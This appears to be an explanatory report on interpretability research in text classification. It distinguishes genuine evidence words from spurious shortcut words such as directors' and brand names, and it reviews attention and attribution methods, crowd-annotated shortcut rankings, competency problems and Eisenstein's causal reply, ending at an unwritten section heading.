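# Important Words and Shortcut Words: How to Tell Legitimate Evidence from Spurious Reliance in Text Classifiers

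## How does an important word differ from a shortcut?

A text classifier is a program that reads a piece of text and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. Examples include spam filters and systems that flag abusive comments on news sites. A sentiment classifier labels the opinion in a text, such as a sentence from a film review, as "positive" or "negative". Developers usually train a classifier on examples rather than write its rules by hand. They collect thousands of texts with correct labels, called training labels, which come from human readers or from reviewers' star ratings. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs agree with most of the labels. Researchers call the trained program a model.

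Software splits a text into units called tokens, which the model receives in sequence. A token is usually a whole word, but BERT, a 2018 Google language model used in much of the research on this subject, splits some words into fragments. Researchers can rejoin the fragments and add up their scores, so referring to words throughout does little harm.

Some tokens affect a classifier's output far more than others, and an importance score measures how much each one contributes, by some stated method. A high score doesn't mean that a word is a good reason for a prediction, even when the model is accurate. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a classifier on sentences from film reviews and picked out eight words with large scores. Four of them look like sound evidence about a film: "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" for a positive label,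 and "boring" and "failure" for a negative one. Two others are names, which express no opinion. "Spielberg" counted towards a positive label because many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews, and "Seagal", the surname of an actor best known for martial-arts films, counted towards a negative one.

Words like "masterpiece" are genuine tokens because their meaning helps determine the correct label. "Spielberg" is a shortcut, or spurious, token. The model uses it because it co-occurs with a label, though it does not help determine that label.

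### What an importance score measures

Wang and Culotta's scores were the coefficients of a logistic regression, one of the simplest text classifiers. It ignores word order and has one coefficient for each word in its vocabulary. To classify a sentence, it multiplies each word's count by that word's coefficient, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into the probability of a positive label with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A word's coefficient is therefore the change in z when the word occurs once more and all other counts stay the same. If the coefficient is 1, each additional occurrence multiplies the odds of a positive label by about 2.7, and if it is negative, each additional occurrence lowers the odds.

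BERT has no such list of one number per word. At each layer it computes a new vector (a row of numbers) for every position in the sentence by mixing information from the vectors at all positions, and the attention scores are the weights in that mixture. An attention score measures how much the model draws on one token's vector at one point in the computation, not the word's effect on the final label. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the vector at a given position may already contain information from other words by the time the model weighs it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention scores often fail to correlate with importance measures that do trace the effect on the output. The debate over what attention explains has continued since then, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024)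 finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that tracks the model's output more directly. It starts from a neutral baseline input (for text, often vectors of zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. The tokens' scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the real text and its output on the baseline.

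Measuring the response only at the real input, rather than along the whole line, can miss a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a tiny network that has a single input x. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a score based on the slope there gives x no credit, although only x could have raised the output. The average slope from 0 to 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the entire change in output.

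These methods can rank different words highest, but each takes a model and some text and returns a number about the model. None of them uses information about what a film review is for.

### "Spielberg is a good director"

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, build their explanation around this sentence. In a sentiment classifier that has learned to treat the name as a positive sign, they expect high attention scores for both "good" and "Spielberg", and lower ones for "is", "a" and "director". They report no measured scores for this illustration. Replacing "good" with "bad" turns praise into complaint and so changes the correct label, while replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name leaves the sentence exactly as favourable as before. The attention scores alone would therefore not show which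 of the two words bears on the correct label.

Wang and colleagues sort tokens into three rough categories. Genuine tokens causally affect the task's label, and a good model should rely on them. Spurious tokens correlate with the label but don't causally affect it. All remaining tokens, such as words that don't help the model predict the label, are "others". Genuine and spurious tokens both influence predictions, so a search for influential words will find both.

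To distinguish important words from shortcuts, Wang and Culotta propose asking human annotators a yes-or-no question: all else being equal, would one expect this word to be a determining factor in assigning a label to the sentence? The question is based on a thought experiment about how likely the label would be to change if another word replaced this one. Wang and Culotta deliberately stay out of the long philosophical debate about causation.

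In this test, "label" means the correct label, the one a competent reader would give. Whether the model's *prediction* would change is a question about reliance, the degree to which a prediction depends on a feature. "Spielberg" is a shortcut because the prediction can change while the correct label stays the same.

The test also does not require a genuine word to settle the label by itself ("good" can appear in "not good"), or a spurious word to carry no information. On the second point, Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to the identities of the actors, though not independent of them. Sentiment and cast are not independent because some actors appear in better films than others, so knowing who is in a film helps predict the sentiment of a review. Invariance means that the correct label stays the same when one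 changes only an actor's name in the review.

The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a correlation gets into the data. Some background factor must be informative about both the words of the text and the label, and its link to the label must be one that could fail elsewhere. In the film reviews, this factor is the director. The director affects which names appear in a review and, in the training data, is also correlated with how much the reviewer liked the film. That correlation may not hold for the director's next film.

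Wang and colleagues also show two realistic-looking failures. In the first, a reviewer calls Spielberg a great spinner of yarns but complains that this time he did not deliver, and the classifier outputs "positive". In the second, someone praises the New York Subway for sparing passengers the traffic, and the classifier outputs "negative". Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to "Spielberg" and "New York Subway". They may well be right, but each sentence contains another word that could explain the error, "great" in the first and "stuck" in the second. A wrong prediction on a sentence containing a name is weak evidence that the name caused the error. To test that, one would change the name and see whether the prediction changes.

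### Two claims, four combinations

Calling a word important makes a claim about a model. Calling it a shortcut adds a second claim, about the task, that the word does not help determine the correct label. Each claim can be true whether or not the other is, which gives four combinations.

| Combination | Does the model use it? | Does it help to determine the correct label? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
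| Used and genuine | Yes | Yes | "good" in "Spielberg is a good director" |
| Used and spurious (a shortcut) | Yes | No | "Spielberg" in the same sentence |
| Genuine but ignored | No, or hardly | Yes | The shape of an object, for image classifiers that go by surface texture |
| Correlated with the label but unused | No | No | The name of an actor that goes with good reviews, in a model whose predictions stay the same when the name changes |

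The third row comes from work on images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes standard networks that classify objects largely by texture and mostly disregard overall shape. Given a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, such a network outputs "elephant", even though shape is excellent evidence of what an animal is.

The fourth row shows why counting is not enough to find shortcuts. A spurious correlation in a dataset becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it, and a word can correlate very strongly with a label in the training data without affecting what the model does. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report a strongly correlated pattern that neither of their two models exploited.

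A perfect list of important words would include the words in the first two rows and leave out those in the last two. The words in the last two rows don't fit clearly into the three categories of Wang and colleagues. Good evidence that the model ignores is "genuine" because it affects the label, but "other" because the model doesn't use it. This matters little for their project, which is to find shortcuts among the words a model does use. But it matters to anyone who inspects an importance list and finds nothing objectionable, because the model may still be neglecting the best evidence in the text.

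The scores also can't separate the first row from the second, because a shortcut can have a larger score than real evidence. In Wang and Culotta's film-review classifier, for example, "Seagal" had a larger coefficient than "failure".

Telling the two rows apart requires knowledge of the task. If the task were instead to sort the same reviews by director, a classifier should give great weight to "Spielberg", and "good" would be useless to it. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without knowledge of the domain. Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that the intended solution to a problem depends on who is judging, though people often have clear expectations about it. Researchers disagree about how broadly to use the word "spurious", and some apply it to every correlation between a single word and a label, but "Spielberg" in a sentiment classifier counts as spurious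 on all of these accounts.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

Developers test a classifier on held-out data, which are examples they set aside before training. They normally choose these at random from the same collection. This is a fair test of whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but it doesn't reveal shortcuts, because a random sample contains the same correlations as the rest of the collection.

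Suppose that 90% of reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, in both the training data and the test data. A model that outputs "positive" whenever his name occurs will be right on 90% of those test reviews. Now suppose he makes a bad film, and 80 of the next 100 reviews that mention him are negative. The same model will be right on only 20 of them, even though its score on the original test set has not changed.

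Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about what they looked like. At least three rules fitted the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three would pass a test drawn from the same source, and the network had no way to identify the intended rule from the training data.

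A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Wang and Culotta's example is the new Spielberg film. Feder and colleagues describe a more serious one, in which a medical centre trains a classifier to detect diagnoses in patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how they write up their notes. The classifier puts weight on formatting markers, which help to identify the hospital, and its accuracy drops on records from hospitals outside the training set.

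A drop of this kind is a symptom of shortcuts, but the predictive value of genuine words can also change. Feder and colleagues observe that "boring" might be a stronger negative sign in book reviews than in kitchen appliance reviews. They do not count this as a spurious correlation, because calling something boring is directly relevant to the verdict in both kinds of review.

Shortcuts can also do harm without a distribution shift. In toxicity detection, where a classifier labels online comments as abusive or acceptable, words for certain ethnic groups may correlate with the toxic label because members of those groups are often harassed. A model that treats these words as signs of toxicity will wrongly flag harmless comments that mention the groups. If such comments make up a small part of the test set, the errors hardly affect average accuracy.

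High overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy in particular groups, as Ravuru and Srivastava's results show. They trained BERT in the ordinary way on CivilComments, a collection of online comments annotated for eight demographic identities, and measured its accuracy in sixteen groups, one for each pairing of an identity with a label. Overall accuracy was 92.59%, but accuracy in the worst group was 58.97%, on a task with two possible answers. RoBERTa, a model of similar design with stronger pretraining, did slightly worse in its own worst group, at 55.66%. The group figures do not by themselves identify the words responsible, but they give a reason to look for them that the overall figure does not.

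## Why do sentiment words top the importance lists?

A search for shortcuts often starts with a ranking of the words that most affect a model's predictions. For a sentiment classifier, words such as "terrific" and "heartfelt" tend to rank highest. A model that has learned the task should produce such a ranking, because reviewers use these words to give their opinions. Wang and colleagues ranked words from three collections of reviews and had people check the top ones, with very different results for each collection.

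### From attention scores to a ranked list

Wang and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank), which contains 67,349 training sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. They ran this model on the same sentences and on Yelp reviews. For the third collection, they trained a separate model on 80,000 Amazon reviews of kitchen products and ran it on another 10,000.

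Six steps turn each run into a ranked list.

1. Collect attention scores from the final layer. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and the classifier computes the label from the marker's vector. The attention scores for the marker give the weight of each word in that vector. BERT computes several sets of these scores side by side, one for each "attention head", and the method averages them.
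2. Weight the scores by the prediction. If the model favours a positive label, multiply each word's attention score by the probability of that label. If it favours a negative label, multiply by the probability of a negative label and put a minus sign in front.
3. Average each word's signed scores over the whole collection.
4. Divide each word's average by the sum of the averages for all words in the vocabulary.
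5. Take the logarithm, because some of the resulting numbers are too small for a computer to handle reliably.
6. Subtract a penalty for rarity, λ / log(1 + c), where c is the number of times the word occurs and λ is a constant that the researcher chooses.

Here is an example of the first three steps, with made-up numbers. In "a terrific film", "terrific" has an attention score of 0.30 and the model outputs "positive" with probability 0.98, so the signed score is 0.294. In "a terrific cast, wasted", "terrific" has an attention score of 0.10 and the model outputs "negative" with probability 0.90, so the signed score is −0.09. The average of the two signed scores is 0.102. A word like "film" appears in both praise and complaints, so its positive and negative scores largely cancel out.

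The probability in step 2 is for the whole sentence, so every word in a sentence gets the same multiplier. Within a sentence, any difference in importance score between "terrific" and a name next to it comes only from attention.

Wang and colleagues added the rarity penalty because some words that occurred only a few times got very high scores by chance. The penalty falls steeply at first and then levels off. The values below use λ = 8 and natural logarithms.

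| Times the word occurs | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 1.0 |

Because the scores are logarithms by this point, subtracting a penalty is the same as dividing the original score. The penalties for a word seen 3 times and one seen 3,000 times differ by about 4.8, so the rare word needs an original score nearly 120 times as large to reach the same rank.

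The choice of λ therefore affects which words make the list. Wang and colleagues compared the top 50 words for λ = 4, 6, 8 and 10. The lists for 8 and 10 share 92% of their words, but the lists for 4 and 10 share only 56%, so 22 of the 50 words differ. Their conclusion that the method is not very sensitive to λ is fair for the higher values, but not across the full range.

The published formula and pseudocode differ at step 3. The formula divides a word's total score by the number of word positions in the collection, which favours common words, while the pseudocode divides it by the number of times the word occurs. Wang and colleagues probably ran something closer to the pseudocode, because the formula would make it hard for rare words to get very high scores by accident.

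The other gap is in step 5. Only positive numbers have a real logarithm, but a word that appears mostly in negative reviews, such as "dreadful", will have a negative average after step 3. If the averages for the whole vocabulary add up to a positive total, the word's score is still negative after step 4, and step 5 is undefined for it. If the total is negative, step 5 is undefined for words of praise instead. The paper gives no rule for these cases. All the top words it prints for SST-2 are words of praise, which would fit a program that skips negative words. But a list from a later stage of the same work includes "recycled", which one would expect mostly in complaints. If the program did skip negative words, the results for the top 50 describe only words associated with positive reviews.

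### What the top words were

Three crowd workers judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the shortcut precision of the ranking alone, which is the share of words on a list that the workers judged to be shortcuts. It also gives some of the top words that Wang and colleagues print for each collection.

| Collection | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Some of the top words |
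|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0% | 5% | 2% | terrific, impeccable, exhilarating, heartfelt |
| Yelp | 10% | 5% | 18% | Awesome, Excellent, attentive, worth |
| Amazon Kitchen | 70% | 80% | 78% | Cuisinart, Pyrex, utensils, thermometer |

On SST-2 these percentages reflect a single word out of 50. On Yelp the annotators found nine shortcuts in the top 50, eight of which ranked below the top 20. On the kitchen reviews they found 39 in the top 50. Cuisinart and Pyrex, both kitchenware brands, are on the paper's list of shortcuts that annotators confirmed.

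The Yelp list is less clear-cut than the percentages suggest. Its first ten printed words include "is", "Very" and "Definitely", none of which expresses an opinion by itself. The annotators counted only one shortcut in the top ten, so if the paper prints the words in rank order, they must have judged that at least two of these three determine the sentiment. Perhaps they saw the words in phrases like "Definitely recommend".

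### Why "terrific" belongs at the top

The label on a film-review sentence records whether the reviewer liked the film. In "a terrific film", only "terrific" carries that information, so a model that gave the word no weight could not reliably predict the label. The same holds for thousands of other sentences with other words of praise or blame, and the dependable way to match their training labels is to respond to those words. It would be much more surprising if a sentiment classifier's top 50 contained none of them.

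The 2% on SST-2 therefore doesn't mean that the ranking failed. Wang and colleagues designed this stage to collect every word that affects predictions, genuine or spurious, and they expected many of the top words to be genuine. But anyone who treated the ranking as a list of shortcuts would be wrong about 49 out of 50 words on SST-2.

### Why kitchen reviews look so different

Wang and colleagues do not explain why the share of shortcuts is so much higher for kitchen reviews, and their experiment does not isolate a cause. The explanations below are inferences from the experiment's design.

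One difference is the training data. The kitchen model trained on kitchen reviews, so it could learn associations between brand names and labels. The Yelp list comes from the model trained on film sentences. That model can apply "Excellent" to a restaurant as easily as to a film, but it had no chance to learn which dishes or restaurant features go with good or bad ratings. The 18% for Yelp is therefore weak evidence about the shortcuts that a classifier trained on Yelp reviews would learn.

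This cannot account for the 2% on SST-2, because the film model produced that list from its own training sentences. The type of writing may matter more there. A film critic's sentence is often mostly a judgement, while people who review a saucepan describe what they bought, what they wanted it for and whether it came on time. "Bought" and "Arrived" are among the top words for kitchen reviews. A brand such as Pyrex may also recur in many product reviews, while any one director appears in only a few film sentences. The rarity penalty would then push the director down the list. So the nearly clean list for SST-2 does not prove that the film model ignores names, because "Spielberg" could influence the prediction for every sentence that contains it and still miss the top 50.

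Some of the difference may come from the scoring. Signed scores for a neutral word cancel out only if the model gives positive and negative labels about equally often. If most kitchen reviews are positive, "utensils" will get a positive average because it is common in kitchen reviews. Wang and colleagues do not give the balance of positive and negative reviews when they describe the data. A surplus of positive predictions could also explain why "is" appears on the Yelp list.

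A word's spelling could also affect its rank, because Wang and colleagues add up the attention scores of a word's fragments. A word split into three fragments, each with a score of 0.05, gets 0.15, while a word that BERT keeps whole needs a single score of 0.15 to match it. BERT's vocabulary is unlikely to contain "Cuisinart" as one piece, so the brand may rank high partly because it is split into fragments. The kitchen model's reliance on the word is therefore less certain than its rank suggests, but this doesn't change the annotators' judgment that "Cuisinart" does not determine the sentiment of a review.

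### Higher scores do not mean better evidence

A high cut-off on importance scores would not reliably leave only genuine words, because shortcuts can also score near the maximum. After Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the shortcuts in the top 10 for kitchen reviews averaged 0.98. The only shortcut in the SST-2 top 50 scored about 0.96.

The same thing happens in Wang and Culotta's logistic regression, a much simpler model without attention, where "Seagal" has more weight than "failure". They took words with coefficients of about 1.0 or more in either direction as candidates for study, which gave them 366 words from 10,662 sentences. A higher cut-off would have removed "failure" before "Seagal".

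A logistic regression gives a word a large coefficient when the word helps predict the training labels beyond what the other words already predict, whether or not it expresses an opinion. If nearly every sentence about Seagal is negative, his name predicts a negative label as well as an insult does. "Failure" may be a less reliable predictor because a good film can be about failure, but this explanation of the two coefficients is a guess.

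Some shortcuts with large coefficients are not names, so a filter that removes names would miss them. For example, Wang and Culotta classed "animated" as spurious because it counted towards a positive label, although it usually just identifies the type of film under review.

### Would a better importance method help?

Attention is a disputed measure of importance. Wang and colleagues tried replacing it with integrated gradients and compared the two methods after the full procedure, which includes two later steps that filter out genuine words.

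| Collection | Importance method | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Attention | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| SST-2 | Integrated gradients | 30% | 30% | 34% |
| Yelp | Attention | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| Yelp | Integrated gradients | 50% | 55% | 60% |

In the top 50 words, integrated gradients found one more shortcut than attention on SST-2 (17 against 16) and two more on Yelp (30 against 28). In the top 10, it found one fewer on each. These differences are too small to favor either method for finding shortcuts. Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that their procedure works with more than one importance method. It is also evidence that changing the method does not solve the original problem, because a large share of the words on every list were still not shortcuts, even after filtering. With attention, filtering had raised the share of shortcuts on SST-2 from 2% to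 32%, a far larger change than any from switching methods.

The comparison is limited because it leaves out the kitchen reviews and has no count for integrated gradients before filtering. Two lists can also have the same share of shortcuts but contain different words.

Theory gives a reason not to expect too much from changing the importance method. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) cites a 2024 theorem by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues about methods, including integrated gradients, that are linear and whose scores add up to the change in the model's output. Such methods can do no better than random guessing on some precisely specified tasks, including identifying spurious features. The theorem does not imply that they always fail, and Nguyen notes that integrated gradients does not meet its conditions in some networks.

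### Rankings from newer models

Wang and colleagues published these results in 2022, using a model from 2018. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, studied importance scores in a wider range of classifiers, all small by current standards. They used DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT), BART-large and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 2024 model of the same general type as the models behind chatbots. Besides attention and integrated gradients, they tested occlusion, which hides one word at a time and measures how far the model's output falls.

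Sentiment words again score high in their illustrations. "Superb" gets 0.82 in a sentence that praises a film's acting but complains about its plot, and "boring" gets 0.75 in a sentence that calls a film boring and predictable. These are two chosen examples, so they do not show how often such words rank first.

Chen and Besenk's deletion experiment is more informative. They deleted the word with the highest occlusion score from SST-2 sentences and counted how often the prediction changed. For DistilBERT, it changed in 17.57% of cases, compared with 12.10% when they deleted a random word. For BART-large, the figures were 18.31% and 11.99%. For Qwen, in its ordinary classifier form, they were 15.40% and 14.83%, so the ranking was hardly better than picking a word at random.

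Chen and Besenk then used automatic checks to discard edited sentences that had changed in meaning or no longer read naturally. For edits that deleted the top-scoring word, the rate for DistilBERT fell from 17.57% to 1.71%. We would expect roughly this if the top-scoring words are often genuine evidence, because deleting "superb" can remove a sentence's verdict, and the prediction should then change. But the drop is larger than changes in meaning alone would produce, because the checks also reject clumsy sentences, and human judges found fewer than half of the sentences with a simple deletion fluent.

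Some high-scoring words were also shortcuts. Chen and Besenk examined 2,320 changed predictions that passed the checks, across film reviews, news articles and software issue reports. Nearly half of the words responsible were nouns or names. In one case, deleting "(AFP)", a news agency's abbreviation, from a headline about European stocks changed the topic the model assigned. The checks favour edits that preserve meaning, so they tend to keep words like "AFP" and screen out words like "superb". Nouns and names could therefore make up a smaller share of the full rankings.

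Models that generate text add another complication, because they can classify a review by writing the word "positive". The analyst then has to decide which number to explain and which words may receive an importance score. Nguyen measured how much these decisions matter by applying integrated gradients to OLMoE, an open language model, on 120 general-knowledge questions. The number to explain could be the model's raw score for the next word or the probability calculated from it. The five top-ranked prompt words under these two choices overlapped by only 54% on average, although the model, question and answer were the same.

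Nguyen also found that words the model had already written in its answer received 29% of the total importance, slightly more than the 25% that went to the question. This would not happen with a classifier that answers in a single word, because it has no earlier words to draw on. But if the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label, its own phrase "this review is enthusiastic" might rank above anything in the review.

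The rankings still gave information about the model. For 91% of the words the model had generated, Nguyen found that removing words in order of importance affected its output more than removing them in random order. Neither Nguyen nor Chen and Besenk had people sort the top-ranked words into genuine and spurious, so the shares of 2%, 18% and 78% describe only BERT.

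## Is every single-word cue a shortcut?

This report has so far treated sentiment words as legitimate evidence because their meaning helps determine the correct label. In *Competency Problems*, however, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that no single word should carry information about the label in a language-understanding task, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. On this view, the correlation between "amazing" and favourable film reviews is spurious, just like the correlation between "Spielberg" and favourable reviews.

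Their reason is that context can change what a word contributes. "Amazing" can follow a negation or appear in a sarcastic remark, so a competent speaker would not judge a review by that word alone. A program that outputs "positive" whenever a review contains "amazing" may still score well on real reviews, because most people who use the word liked the film. That score is poor evidence that the program can read a sentence.

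Gardner and colleagues grant that the correlation is useful for classifying film reviews accurately, but they call it a red herring when the aim is to build a machine that understands how people express sentiment in language.

### What a competency problem is

A competency problem is a task in which every label is equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, p(y | x) = 0.5 for every word, where x is the presence of the word and y is a positive label. Half of the texts containing "amazing" would be positive, and the same would hold for "boring", "film" and "Spielberg". Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of simple features is somewhat arbitrary, but they believe that using words is uncontroversial.

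In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give a dataset of four texts that meets the definition. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no word predicts the label by itself, but anyone who knows English can label all four texts.

A model that has learned this task properly still has to use the word "good", since replacing it with "bad" always reverses the label. The definition rules out a correlation between the word alone and the label, but a model can still use the word together with its neighbours. "Good" could therefore rank high on an importance list even for a model that understands the texts perfectly.

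In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) read Gardner and colleagues as opposing any reliance on a single feature. They object that a model's output should depend on a word like "not", because the label is often impossible to determine without it. That is true, but a competency problem allows for this dependence. Joshi and colleagues also concede that their own definition, taken strictly, may make every feature spurious, because context can alter the effect of any word.

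The assumption is easier to accept outside sentiment analysis. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The label describes a relation between the sentences, so the presence of "nobody" in the pair should not help predict it. But in SNLI, a large dataset for this task, "nobody" almost always appears with the label "contradiction". In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) count 2,368 training examples that contain "nobody" and have that label, and only 13 with any other label. Crowd workers tend to negate the first sentence when they need to write a contradiction.

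### How biased collection creates a correlation

Gardner and colleagues model how such correlations get into a dataset as a process of rejection. Suppose a person draws film reviews from an imaginary unbiased source, where exactly half of the texts containing "amazing" are positive. If they draw a negative text that contains "amazing", they reject it with probability r and draw again. They keep all other texts. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles the effect of many human biases, not that anyone builds a dataset this way.

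Let f be the probability that a text from the unbiased source contains the word. On any one draw, the person keeps a positive text with the word with probability f/2, and a negative text with the word with probability (1 − r)f/2. A rejection only leads to another draw under the same rule, so it leaves the ratio between the two unchanged. Among the texts in the finished dataset that contain the word, the positive share is

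p(y | x) = (f/2) / (f/2 + (1 − r)f/2) = 1 / (2 − r).

The word's frequency f cancels out. With r = 0.5, 100 positive and 100 negative texts become 100 positive and 50 negative, so the positive share is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

A real dataset might show a share of 0.67 by luck, particularly if the word is rare. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a standard test of proportions:

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

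p̂ is the observed share of positive texts, and n is the number of times the word occurs. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation if the true share is 0.5, and z is the observed deviation divided by that size. If p̂ = 0.67, the typical chance deviation is 0.1 and z is about 1.7 for a word that occurs 25 times, compared with 0.05 and about 3.3 for a word that occurs 100 times. A one-sided test at the 1% level requires a z of at least 2.3, so only the word with 100 occurrences passes.

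Collecting more texts from the same source doesn't help, because the expected share stays at 1 / (2 − r) however large the dataset becomes. Only the random variation around that value shrinks. With r = 0.5, the standard deviation of the observed share is about 9 percentage points for 25 occurrences and 5 for 100. (The variance formula printed in the paper contains a stray square, but the z-test doesn't use it.)

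Testing thousands of words at once requires a stricter threshold, because some words would pass a looser one by chance. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues divide the 1% significance level by the number of words, which raises the required z to about 5. The table applies that threshold to a task with two labels and shows roughly how often a word must occur before its expected share would pass.

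| Rejection probability r | Expected positive share | Occurrences needed for z = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 9,000 |
| 0.25 | 57% | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 225 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 40 |

Even a slight bias becomes detectable if the word is common enough. Gardner and colleagues conclude that larger datasets are more likely to contain "artifacts", but they define an artifact as a statistically detectable deviation. They found far fewer artifacts in a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI, although the sample came from the same biased process as the rest. A small dataset can therefore appear free of artifacts just because it has too few examples to detect them.

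The z-score therefore depends on both how strongly a word correlates with a label and how often the word appears. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z-scores for the "neither" label are "for" and "to", which are so common in English that even a slightly uneven split across labels lets them pass the test.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether a model trained on SNLI picks up such correlations by giving it a single word as one sentence and leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability when the word was high-scoring, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neither. On RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the gap for entailment was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues warn that one-word inputs are unnatural and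 may not reflect how a model treats the words in context. The averages also don't separate slight correlations from extreme ones. "Nobody" is almost certainly among the top 50 words for contradiction, and a few words like it could account for much of that label's gap.

Sentiment words seem especially hard to balance. Gardner and colleagues examined film reviews that people had edited just enough to reverse the verdict, and found no apparent difference between the originals and the edited versions in how strongly single words correlated with labels. This is probably because editors turn praise into complaint by replacing "amazing" with "awful", so each word keeps its usual label. In a set of yes-or-no questions, where the edits changed the answer a little less than half the time, almost all word correlations fell below the threshold.

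### Eisenstein's reply

Eisenstein answers with the example "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive labels. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine a group for whom "amazing" is a negative word. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

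He makes the contrast precise with a toy grammar, a set of rules that generates sentences with chosen probabilities. Each sentence has a food, then a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", then an adjective phrase. He stipulates that only the verb and the adjective cause the sentiment label.

The first rule chooses the food and the sentiment together. Praise for pizza and complaints about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while complaints about pizza and praise for sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word is therefore informative about the label, even though changing "pizza" to "sushi" in any sentence never changes that sentence's label.

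Two further rules determine how often speakers use negation. A positive sentence uses "was" and a favourable adjective with probability β₊, and otherwise uses "wasn't" and an unfavourable one. A negative sentence uses "was" and an unfavourable adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise uses "wasn't" and a favourable one. The table shows three settings, with one adjective of each kind and equal numbers of positive and negative sentences.

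| | Label | β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.9 | β₊ = 0.5, β₋ = 0.5 | β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "was delicious" | positive | 45% | 25% | 45% |
| "wasn't disappointing" | positive | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| "was disappointing" | negative | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| "wasn't delicious" | negative | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| Positive share of sentences with "delicious" | | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Positive share of sentences with "wasn't" | | 50% | 50% | 10% |

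When both probabilities are 0.5, "delicious" doesn't predict the label by itself, but replacing it with "disappointing" still reverses the label of every sentence that contains it. Changing a word can therefore change the label even when the two are uncorrelated. As the last column shows, balancing only the adjectives can stop "delicious" from predicting the label but make "wasn't" predict it.

The first column is closest to ordinary English, in which people usually praise food by saying it was delicious rather than that it wasn't disappointing. Eisenstein observes that such a pattern fits no reasonable definition of bias, and that Gardner and colleagues attribute single-word correlations too narrowly to annotators' biases. His grammar is free of correlations between words and the sentiment label only if α is exactly 0 and both β values are exactly one half. A larger grammar would add more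 such conditions, so a natural dataset would almost never meet them all.

If nearly every word correlates with some label, a correlation test can't identify the harmful cases. Eisenstein treats correlation as necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious. One also has to know whether the correct label would change if the word changed, which takes the kind of domain knowledge that Wang and Culotta ask annotators to supply.

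Eisenstein accepts much of the worry behind competency problems, and his reply doesn't remove it. A classifier that looks only at the adjective is right about 90% of the sentences in the first column. In a setting where people used negation more often, so that both β values were 0.6, it would be right about only 60%, although "delicious" would still mean the same thing. He agrees that a model which depends on negation being rare has not mastered the task. He expects word frequencies to vary between settings much more than word meanings do, so he regards the pizza correlation as the more fragile one.

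The causal approach also has gaps. Eisenstein assumes that the text causes the label, as it does when an annotator reads a review and then rates it. But a reviewer may decide on a verdict first and choose the words to fit. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024) points out that for established collections such as Yelp and Amazon reviews, researchers can't ask each reviewer how the text and the rating came about. The toy model also gives no reason to prefer "delicious" to "wasn't" as a cue, since the label responds to both. Many researchers distrust correlations with negation but accept those with adjectives, and Eisenstein says they need a further argument for treating the two differently.

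### Three definitions of "spurious"

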